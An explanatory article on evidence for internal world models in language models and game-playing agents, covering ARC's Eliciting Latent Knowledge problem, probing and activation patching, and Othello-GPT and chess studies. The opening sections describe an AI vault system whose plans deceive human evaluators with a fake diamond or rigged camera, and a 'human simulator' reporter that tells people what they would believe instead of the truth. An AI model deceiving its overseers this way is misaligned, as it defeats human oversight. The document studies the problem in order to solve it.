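# Evidence for queryable internal world models in language models and game-playing agents

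## What a reporter needs from a predictor, and how researchers look inside a network

A neural network trained to predict text or win a board game gets feedback only on its outputs. The training signal contains no labels for where the pieces stand, where a city lies or what year it is. Researchers have nevertheless found quantities inside such networks that match board positions, map coordinates, dates, chess concepts and even moves the network has yet to make. Researchers commonly call such a structure a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state of some domain. Only some world models also include rules for how the state changes, and this difference matters a good deal for what one can do with them.

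People would like to ask a network about facts it has worked out on the way to its output. A second model might read those facts from the network's internals and report them in plain language. The best-known statement of this idea is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published that December by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group in California. It describes the problem, now called ELK, of getting a trained model to report facts that it uses but does not show in its outputs.

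### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. It has a camera and many sensors and actuators, which together are too complicated for a person to operate, so software operates them. A learned predictor takes the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record if the vault carried them out. People judge samples of this predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. A search then runs through many candidate sequences, and the vault carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to this model.

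A plan that leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal can look as good on camera as one that stops the thief. Extra cameras help against the tricks that people foresee, but ARC wanted a method that would also work against the ones they don't. It hoped to use the predictor's computation. To forecast the footage correctly for a plan that involves a fake, the predictor must take the fake into account somewhere in that computation, even though the video it outputs shows only something that looks like a diamond.

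ARC's remedy is to train a reporter. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor's computation as two stages, one that works out what is going on and one that turns the result into video. The reporter is a second output head that shares all of the first stage's computation but answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" instead of producing video. Nobody can reliably label the hard cases, because people misjudge them. So the trainers label easy cases, in which a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious, and hope that the reporter still answers correctly when the plans become sophisticated.

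Two very different reporters would pass this training: a direct translator and a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues define them by assuming that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, and the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, the translator searches the points for the diamond and answers "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

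In the training set, the person always believes the truth, so the two reporters give identical answers and have the same loss, the number that training minimizes. The data therefore do not favor either one. If the labels contain a few human errors, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces them. The reporters differ only when the deception is good enough to fool a person, which is the case a reporter is needed for.

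Preferring the simpler reporter does not always select the direct translator over the human simulator. A penalty on complexity might be expected to favour translation, since the translator needs only a dictionary and the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, but the dictionary grows with the predictor. ARC's counterexample uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, some that sit still and some that drift diagonally. A direct translator must store the exact cell pattern of every object, which takes space in proportion to the number of cells. The human rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so the human simulator is simpler when the objects are large enough.

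Another of ARC's proposals bears more closely on how a network has to be organized. The predictor computes where the diamond is before it renders the final footage, so a penalty could push the reporter to read early variables rather than late ones. This fails if a robber first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if the theft will go unnoticed. Once the camera is rigged, what the human will believe is already certain, but whether the theft will happen is not, so a reporter penalized for reading late variables can answer from the human's belief. Christiano and colleagues found counterexamples like this to every simple proposal, but did not conclude that the problem was hopeless. *ARC's first technical report*, the note in which the Alignment Research Center announced the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Researchers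 have since trained reporters on real networks, with mixed results.

### The same problem without a vault

The vault is an illustration. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues state the problem in general terms, with far fewer assumptions. They start from any architecture $M_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, any loss function $\mathcal{L}$, and an optimisation algorithm that finds parameters with a low loss. The loss might come from modelling video or predicting the labels that people give to images, or it might be a surrogate loss for reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and receives a reward.

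A solution supplies a modified architecture $M^{+}_\theta$ and a procedure for training it. The modified architecture has the same inputs and outputs as the original, but after producing its usual output it can also answer a question $Q$ in natural language. Training must use about as much computation as the original procedure, and the finished model must run in similar time and reach a similar loss when nobody asks it a question. Most importantly, when someone asks $Q$, the model must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

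That statement does not mention a predictor. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues add that it applies almost verbatim to model-free agents, provided the agent has acquired some knowledge that helps it reach a low loss. Model-free agents learn from reward and have no component built to predict their environment.

The SmartVault design needs a separable predictor, but the general problem does not. In the vault, the predictor is a different program from the search, so an engineer can query it about actions that the vault will never take. The predictor is also divided internally. It works out what will happen before rendering it, which gives the reporter a place to attach. ARC presents this inner division as a caricature and acknowledges in another footnote that a real model need not have such parts. A model-free agent has neither division by design. It has a policy, which maps situations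 to choices of action. ELK still makes sense for such an agent, but researchers have to look inside it to find out whether training built anything for a reporter to read beyond the choice itself.

### What would count as knowing

Everything above leans on the word "know". Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition, and they expect none until someone solves the problem. What they offer is a set of informal features that together make a clear case. They say openly that these are not necessary conditions, and that they do not know how to test for them in an arbitrary situation. Suppose the question concerns some real thing $Z$ (whether the diamond is in the room), the model answers $A$, and the right answer is $A'$. The case is clear when:

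- the question is unambiguously about $Z$, and $A$ and $A'$ are very different answers;
- $Z$ has observable effects that the human roughly understands, and the model can predict how people use the relevant words;
- $Z$ matters to the loss, so that the best output would have been different if $Z$ had been different;
- some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with $Z$, and that correlation is causally responsible for the model's lower loss;
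- on the input in question, the same feature lets the model do better than it would have done in a world where $A$ was right.

The requirement about a feature of the computation matters most for anyone examining the inside of an actual network, and it has parts that can be checked separately. The table lists the tests that recur in later sections. Their names and grouping are this reference's, not ARC's.

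| Test | What has to hold | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe recovers the fact from the network's activations better than from the raw input or from an untrained network | A feature correlates with $Z$ |
| Used | Changing the representation changes the output as a change in the fact would | The correlation is causally responsible for lower loss |
| Consistent | The network treats histories that lead to the same state alike, and different states differently | The correlation is robust, and it is with $Z$ itself |
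| Separable | One can read how things are or will be apart from the choice of output or action | The SmartVault design; ARC's criteria do not include it |

Editing experiments only partly test what ARC's wording requires. To show that a model uses a feature, an experimenter changes the feature and checks whether the output changes. ARC's wording also requires that using the feature lower the model's loss, and an edit can change the output through a path that contributed little to the model's performance. The evidence is stronger when the output changes to match the edit. If an edit removes the diamond from the representation, for example, the model should forecast an empty pedestal, and a garbled forecast would be weak evidence.

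Consistency needs an example. Two different orders of moves can lead to the same chess position. If a network's internal board comes out differently for the two orders, then the feature tracks something other than the position, perhaps the recent moves, and a reporter that relied on it would change its answer when the fact had not changed. (ARC also writes about consistency, but there it is mostly a property of the reporter's answers.)

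Separability is the hardest to test. If an agent locks the door exactly when a robber approaches, a probe for "robber nearby" could score perfectly by reading the decision to lock. The score alone doesn't show whether the probe is reading a representation of the robber or of the action. Separating the two requires situations in which the robber is there but the agent does something else, or in which the agent locks the door for another reason. The same problem applies to representations of the future. A policy network may contain something that corresponds to the next few moves of its own plan, but that is far less than a predictor that an engineer could query about a move the network has rejected.

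### Activations and probes

The raw material for all of these tests is activations, the numbers that a network computes inside itself while it processes one input. Most of the language models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and in some game experiments single moves, and assigns each token a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $\ell$, then

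$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)},$$

where $a_i^{(\ell)}$ comes from the attention heads, which carry information between positions, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ comes from a small feed-forward network (an MLP) that works on each position alone. The running total bears the name residual stream. After the last layer a matrix turns it into logits, one score for each possible next token. Many game-playing agents use convolutional networks, whose activations form a grid laid out like the board, but the methods below carry over.

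A probe is a small model that an experimenter trains to predict a chosen fact from activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear kind as

$$\hat{y} \sim \mathrm{softmax}(A h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $A$ has one row of weights for each possible answer, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. For a quantity such as latitude the probe is ordinary linear regression, $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$. The simplest nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer in between,

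$$\hat{y} \sim \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h)),$$

with $g$ a function that replaces negative numbers by zero. Its appeal is that a network may store a fact in a form that no weighted sum can extract. The danger is that the probe can do work of its own. As Hewitt and Liang point out, if the activations preserve everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task on top of them.

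A toy case shows how little this takes. Let a network receive two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and suppose that its activations just copy them, $h = (x_1, x_2)$. The fact of interest is whether the bits differ. No linear probe gets this right on more than three of the four possible inputs. Now give the probe two hidden units,

$$u_1 = g(x_1 + x_2), \qquad u_2 = g(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad \hat{y} = u_1 - 2u_2.$$

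| $x_1, x_2$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $\hat{y}$ | Do the bits differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

The probe is right every time, but it does all of the comparing, because the network never compared the bits. If the network had compared them and stored the result as a third number, a linear probe would also have scored 100%, and we would have learned something about the network from that score. Researchers who looked for board positions in Othello-playing transformers ran into this ambiguity.

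Researchers usually guard against this with baselines. Training the same probe on the raw input shows how much of the fact can be recovered without the network. In the toy case, this would have revealed the problem, since the probe does just as well on $x_1$ and $x_2$ directly. Training the probe on the activations of an untrained network with random weights shows what the architecture passes along before any training. Hewitt and Liang added the control task, which measures how much a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, they built a second task in which each word in the vocabulary received a random tag that it kept in every sentence. These tags have no linguistic content, so the probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the probe's accuracies on the two tasks selectivity.

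On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe gained only a tenth of a point on the real tags but was much better at memorising random ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units kept real accuracy at 97.2% and lowered random accuracy to 80.6%. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the 1,000-unit probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). It is hard to tell what a high score from such a probe shows about the network.

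Control tasks assume that activations cannot contain the answers to a random task, so any success on it must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption. Its own probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of the methods compared, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. Random tags depend on word identity, and activations carry a lot of information about word identity, so some probes will do well on the random task for reasons that have little to do with their power to compute. Selectivity is useful as a warning, but I would not read it as a measure of how much the network represents.

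A weak probe with good baselines can still mislead. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that may succeed only by identifying words, because particular words tend to belong to particular categories. In the paper's experiments on a speech model, a probe recovered who was speaking with 94.5% accuracy and which speech sound they were making with 70.3%, but comparing these scores does not establish which of the two matters more in the representation.

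ARC's worry about reporters closely resembles the strong-probe problem. Christiano and colleagues discuss interpretability in an appendix, where they grant that if a single neuron represented "there is a diamond in the room", finding it would be fairly straightforward, though one would still have to rule out a neuron for "the human thinks there is a diamond". The task is hard when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the internals, because the reporter then needs so much capacity that it can make up the structure its trainers hope to find. The human simulator is a strong probe in this sense, since it computes a plausible answer from the predicted footage and would do so even if the rest of the predictor's internals were noise.

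### Changing activations to see what happens

Probes can show at most that a fact is readable from a network's activations. To find out whether the network uses the fact, researchers change the activations and observe how the output changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a linear probe to find the directions that carry a feature, deleted those directions from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. Researchers can also push the activations along a direction by adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector, a technique called steering.

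Activation patching locates information inside a network without a probe. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the activations at one place, such as the MLP output of one layer, with the saved ones. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that place carries information about the landmark. Repeating this at each layer shows where the model carries that information. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, parts that handle English grammar or the general form of a factual statement do not show up. Ablation, an older technique that sets activations to zero, would disturb those parts too.

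Copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour. Copying from corrupted to clean, or noising, tests whether they are necessary for it. The two tests can disagree. If the output needs both component A and component B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no effect. Real networks contain this kind of redundancy. When an experimenter knocks out an attention head, a backup head may compensate, and in one study the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution. If an ablation has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use what was ablated.

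Patching is also limited to the difference between the chosen prompts and supports no claim about behaviour outside them. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied the method of corrupting the prompt and the metric for the effect in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that both choices could change the conclusions. They suspect that some corruptions push the model into states it never enters in normal use. When researchers study a world model, they can patch from another input, which carries over everything that differs between the inputs, or edit along a probe's direction, which targets one fact but inherits any error in the probe's estimate of where that fact is represented.

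### Readable and used can come apart

Probing and patching experiments quite often disagree. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that cover the objects flips the prediction, although probes recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count from those tokens with high accuracy, but patching them no longer affects the prediction. A reporter attached there, where the probes score best, would read information that the network no longer uses for its prediction.

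A truth probe shows a similar split in a language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a published probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether a statement is true. They broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few reusable parts. Removing features that both the probe and the model rely on flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing equally large sets that only the probe relies on flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The ranking of features by alignment with the probe barely correlated with their ranking by importance to the model (a correlation of 0.10). The probe's direction combined many features, and its weights alone could not show which of them the model acts on.

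Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studies how the gap develops during training. The experiment uses Pythia, a family of open language models, in six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, with eight saved checkpoints between step 1,000 and step 143,000. For each of four task families, Xun trains a linear probe to read a target variable relevant to the right answer. Xun then shifts the activations along the probe's direction, $a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell + \lambda \hat{w}$, and measures the change in the margin between the right answer's logit and its nearest rival's. Shifts of the same size in random directions provide a chance baseline.

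The probe could read the variable almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint at every model size, scoring at least 0.990 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' outputs took far longer to reflect the answer. On the same scale, the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.524 to 0.909, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Pushing along the readable direction had no effect distinguishable from chance in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it moved the output away from the right answer. It helped only once, in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. Pushing harder did not improve the results.

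According to Xun's subtitle, representations become readable "before they become causal". The data support the claim about readability, but the representations barely become causal along these directions. The study is a single-author preprint, and both of its pre-registered hypotheses, about when control emerges with scale and with training time, came out indeterminate. A replication on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, counts as weak under Xun's own rules. For the two largest Pythia models, the instrument's noise floor is higher than the largest effect found anywhere in the experiment, so the study could have missed a small real effect there. The grid also has no checkpoint from before training. A near-perfect score at step 1,000, when the 12-billion-parameter model's answers are still close to guesswork, might come from surface features of the prompt that even a random network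 would preserve.

The intervention also limits the result, because Xun edits only one site, by adding along the direction that is best for reading. Tiwari and colleagues' result gives a reason to expect edits along that direction to work poorly even when the model uses the information, because the part the model acts on may be only a fraction of the direction. The variables are contrasts between possible answers in short, controlled tasks, and are unlike the state of a board or a room. The lag is harmless to a reporter in one respect, since a reporter only has to read. But ARC's criteria tie knowledge to a feature that lowers the model's loss, and a probe score of 0.99 at step 1,000 doesn't establish that the feature does so.

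## Board positions in transformers trained on Othello and chess games

Board games suit these tests because a short program can replay the moves and give the exact position after each one, which provides as many correct labels as researchers need for a probe. The program can also list the legal moves in any position, including positions that no game would reach. The network receives only the list of moves, so if its activations encode the board position, it must have learned to do so during training.

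The precursor to this research, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021), tested a chess model without using probes. The model was a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch on up to 200,000 games, with each move written as two tokens, the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. After a sequence of moves, an experimenter can supply only the starting square of the next move, say f1, and see which square the network ranks highest as the destination. If a bishop stands on f1, the answer g1 suggests that the network has lost track of what the piece is, because a bishop cannot move from f1 to g1. With the largest training set, the network completed the move legally 97.7% of the time for the piece that actually moved next in the game, and 91.9% of the time for other pieces that could have moved.

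Those prompts test whether the network can predict where a piece will go. To test whether it can report where a piece is, Toshniwal and colleagues inserted a letter for the piece type before a random 15% of the moves in the training games. After this training, "N" alone prompts the network to output the square of a knight. It named a correct square 100.0% of the time for the type of piece about to move and 99.6% for other types. A network trained on 15,000 games was correct 91.3% and 89.3% of the time. This method queries the network about the board through its ordinary output, and the network learned what "N" means from annotations in its training data. Toshniwal and colleagues did not examine the activations. A later benchmark, *Chess-World-Model* (2026), goes further by training models to output the complete board position after every move.

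### A network that sees only moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) examined the inside of a transformer trained on game moves. They chose Othello, which has simpler rules than chess. Black and white take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs, and every disc trapped this way changes colour. A filled tile stays filled, but its colour can change many times, so working out a disc's colour from the list of moves requires replaying the captures.

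Their network, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each and a vector of 512 numbers at each position in the sequence. It has 25.3 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a later paper on the same network. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each tile that is open at the start of the game. The network is trained only to predict the next token, and nothing in the input indicates that the tokens name places, that C4 lies next to B4, or that two players are taking turns.

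Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The synthetic games contain no strategy, so the best a network can do on them is spread its probability over the legal moves. On held-out games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

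A network could in principle reach an error rate of 0.01% by memorizing transcripts. To test this, Li and colleagues removed every game that begins with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, which eliminates a quarter of all possible games. They then trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. It still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on test sequences it had never seen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some positions from the missing games can also arise after other openings, but the network's input is only the sequence of moves, so memorized transcripts can't explain its accuracy. General rules of thumb that don't require representing the board still could, and error rates alone can't rule them out.

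### Probing for black and white

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each tile to classify it as black, white or empty from the model's activations at the latest move. Always answering "empty" is right for about 53% of tiles. The table gives the lowest error that each kind of probe reached at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
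| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

On a board of 64 tiles, the linear probes' error rate of 20.4% means about 13 wrong tiles, and the nonlinear probes' 1.7% means about one. Training the network improved the linear probes' accuracy only a little but the nonlinear probes' a great deal. On the untrained network, nonlinear probes did hardly better than linear ones, so their extra capacity alone cannot explain how well they recover the board. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board and that the representation is essentially nonlinear.

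The untrained baseline is a good control, but it doesn't rule out a case like the two bits in the previous section. The trained network might do nearly all of the computation and leave one easy step to the probe. A random network would not contain the partial result that the probe needs for that step, so the baseline result would be the same.

### Editing one tile

Li and colleagues next tested whether the network uses what the probe reads. Suppose the probe reports board $B$, and let $B'$ be the same board with one tile changed, for example from white to black. They hold the probe fixed and change the activations until the probe reports $B'$:

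$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector at the latest move, $p_\theta(x)$ is the probe's set of probabilities, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is a loss that falls as the probe gives more probability to $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The calculation is the same as in training a probe, except that it changes the activations and keeps the probe's weights $\theta$ fixed.

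Later layers partly undo a single edit because they also draw on the activations at earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. Li and colleagues therefore edit at one layer, let the network compute the next, and repeat this through the last layer. Starting at layer 4 worked best. Starting earlier disturbs layers that do not yet represent the board reliably, and starting later leaves the network too little computation to turn the new board into new moves.

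To score an edit, they take as many of the network's top-ranked moves as there are legal moves on $B'$, then count as errors the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. They ran 1,000 cases in which legal play could have produced the edited board and 1,000 in which it could not. The average number of errors was 0.12 in the reachable cases and 0.06 in the unreachable ones. Without the edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors against the same boards. Because the network's list has as many moves as there are legal moves, each illegal move on it takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means the network got the whole list right in at least 94% of cases.

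Boards that no sequence of moves can reach are a stricter test, because the network cannot have learned what usually follows them. Its predictions still match the rules of Othello applied to the edited board. The score is limited, because it takes the number of legal moves from the rules and tests only how the network ranks moves. Li and colleagues also compared the network's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the legal moves and saw a similar trend.

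They used the same edit as a diagnostic, flipping each tile in turn and recording how far the probability of a chosen move fell. In the synthetic version, the tiles that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. When a move trapped several discs in one line, only the disc beside the new one mattered. This fits the rules, because if a disc further along the line changes to the mover's colour, the discs before it remain trapped and the move is still legal. In the championship version many other tiles mattered too, as one would expect from a network that predicts strategic moves.

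### "Mine" and "theirs"

The nonlinear probe turned out to be doing part of the calculation itself. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a write-up of about 20 hours of work, reported this first. The full study was *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). It used the synthetic version of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had released and changed only the labels. Each tile was now labeled "mine" if it held a disc of the player about to move, "theirs" if it held an opponent's disc, and "empty" otherwise. Black discs are therefore "mine" at odd-numbered moves and "theirs" at even-numbered ones.

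A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% for the best linear probe and 98.7% for the best nonlinear probe using the labels black, white and empty.

A small example shows why the labels matter so much. Let $p = +1$ when black is to move and $p = -1$ when white is. For a tile with a disc on it, let $r = +1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $r = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. If $c = +1$ stands for black and $c = -1$ for white, then $c = p \times r$:

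| Player to move, $p$ | Relative ownership, $r$ | Colour, $c = p \times r$ |
|---|---|---|
| black, +1 | mine, +1 | black, +1 |
| black, +1 | theirs, −1 | white, −1 |
| white, −1 | mine, +1 | white, −1 |
| white, −1 | theirs, −1 | black, +1 |

Suppose that the activations contain $p$ and $r$. A linear probe for ownership only has to read off $r$. A linear probe for colour would need weights $w_p$ and $w_r$ and a constant $b$ such that $w_p p + w_r r + b$ is positive in the two black rows and negative in the two white ones. The black rows require

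$$w_p + w_r + b > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -w_p - w_r + b > 0,$$

and adding these gives $b > 0$. The white rows require

$$w_p - w_r + b < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -w_p + w_r + b < 0,$$

and adding these gives $b < 0$. No weighted sum can satisfy all four. A probe with two hidden units can, just as it could for the two bits. In this picture, the network has already worked out who owns each disc, and a nonlinear probe contributes only the multiplication.

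*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) offers an explanation for why a linear probe for colour still got about three tiles in four right. The paper fits linear probes to a simple description of the input, which records the discs that each move placed but ignores captures. For black, white and empty, probes on this description are 76.8% accurate and probes on Othello-GPT's activations are 74.5% accurate, so a linear probe for colour gains nothing from the activations beyond what placement provides. For "mine" and "theirs", accuracy is 80.8% from the description and 98.6% from the activations. The difference of about 18 points is the part that requires simulating the flips. The placement description is a more demanding baseline than an untrained network, and published figures for untrained networks disagree. Nanda and colleagues report linear-probe accuracies of 34 to 37% on one, about half of what Li and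 colleagues found.

Better labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues steer the activations at each layer along the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. Removing a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 and 2.73 respectively. This kind of edit works almost perfectly in Othello-GPT, whereas edits along the direction that is best for reading often had little effect on the output of the language models in the previous section.

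Some attention heads also fit the relabelling. They attend only to moves by the player about to move, or only to the opponent's, in a pattern that alternates from one move to the next. First-layer heads also copy forward which tiles players have filled. After this step, partway through the first layer, a linear probe distinguishes empty from filled tiles with 98.9% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues also found directions for which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting such a direction cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses the flips too, though this edit is less clean than the others.

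A researcher who probed only for black and white discs would have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board. People describe an Othello position by colour, but the network represents ownership, which is all that the rules for legal moves require. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" and give an example from physics. If a neuron stores the square of a distance, someone looking for distance will call the representation nonlinear, even though the squared distance is what Newton's law of gravity uses. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) makes a related point about the probes, which treat every tile separately although squares and colours are distinct concepts that combine in the same way across the board.

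This matters for a reporter because the people who train it write questions and labels in their own concepts. Converting Othello-GPT's concepts into theirs takes one multiplication per tile, which is about as simple as a conversion can be, but that was enough to make every linear probe for colour fail.

### Smaller networks and other architectures

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks on synthetic games. In an 8-layer network, linear probes reached 99.5% accuracy when labelling the board's squares as "mine" or "yours", but at most 75.8% when labelling them as black or white. The smallest network they trained, with one layer and one attention head, still picked a legal move about 95% of the time.

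Their test of whether the network uses the board differs from the earlier ones. They choose two possible moves from the same position and give the network the second. They then edit the activations at a single layer so that the probe decodes the board after the first move, and measure whether the network's scores for the next move resemble those the first move would have produced. In the 8-layer network, this worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Editing either of the last two layers had no effect, although the probes there were close to their best. The network has probably finished using the board to choose moves by then, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that edits at late layers come too late to affect the output.

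Hazineh and colleagues found that one-layer networks contained a readable board but did not use it. Probes on a first layer reach only about 91% accuracy, which leaves around six wrong tiles per board, and the placement baseline from *How High Is 0.6?* already reaches 81%. A network that plays legally 95% of the time is unlikely to rely on such an inaccurate board, which would explain why editing it failed. With four layers and one head, the edits worked much as they did in the 8-layer network. These comparisons average over only 50 games, so they are better evidence of where editing works than of how well it works.

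Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello games: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full synthetic dataset, each model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text did not help much, and it often made results worse when there was little Othello data. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 2.8% to 6.2% of the results were wrong.

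Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, which can pick up spurious correlations and show little about how a model arranges information as a whole, so they compare the models with one another. For two models given the same games, they take the final-layer activations and look for a linear map $W$ that carries one set onto the other. In the supervised version, they fit $W$ using pairs of activations from the same step of the same game. In the unsupervised version, they have no pairs, so they train a discriminator network to identify which model a vector came from and train $W$ to make the two models' vectors indistinguishable. A refinement step follows. The score is the cosine similarity of the aligned vectors, which is 100% when they point in the same direction.

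Yuan and Søgaard claim "up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding". Grounding means connecting symbols to the things they stand for. They call it unsupervised because a model trained only on move sequences can pick out the right positions on a board without ever being given pairs of tokens and positions. The similarities they report for individual pairs of models are lower, from 72.6% to 97.2% without supervision.

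They call this more direct evidence of a world model than the probes gave, but the alignment scores are hard to interpret that way. The scores compare models with each other, never with the board, so two models could align because both track something simpler, such as how far the game has gone. The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage all seven still chose an illegal move 24% to 38% of the time on synthetic games. Models that play this badly can align at up to 97%, so a high score can't mean that they share a correct board. In several pairs the unsupervised score even exceeds the supervised one, which suggests that the fitting procedure affects the scores considerably. The study includes no interventions. It extends the earlier work by showing that the low error rates carry over to very different architectures, and it offers some evidence that the models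 organize the games similarly.

### A language model trained on human chess games

Othello-GPT's best results come from training on random games, and the methods had worked poorly on the version trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset was too small. He trained transformers of 8 and 16 layers on 16 million chess games from the public site Lichess, about 120 times the number of human Othello games. The input is each game in ordinary notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), one character at a time, so the network first has to learn what a move is.

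The 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, which has an Elo chess rating of roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't replaying stored games.

Karvonen's linear probes sort each square into 13 classes: empty, or one of six piece types in either colour. He trained one set of probes on white's moves and another on black's. The player to move is constant within each set, so a piece's colour determines whether it belongs to that player, and no multiplication is needed to convert between the two. The probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer network and 99.1% in the 8-layer one, against about 75% for untrained networks. Empty squares raise the untrained networks' accuracy. On a measure that scores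 each class separately from 0 to 1, probes on untrained networks reached about 0.82 for empty squares but mostly 0.5 to 0.7 for pieces, while probes on the trained networks scored above 0.97 for every class.

To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from its activations, and sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions. The input still described a game in which the piece was there. After the edit, 92.0% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on a board without the piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% of its moves were legal on that board, mostly because the network kept moving the piece that the board lacked.

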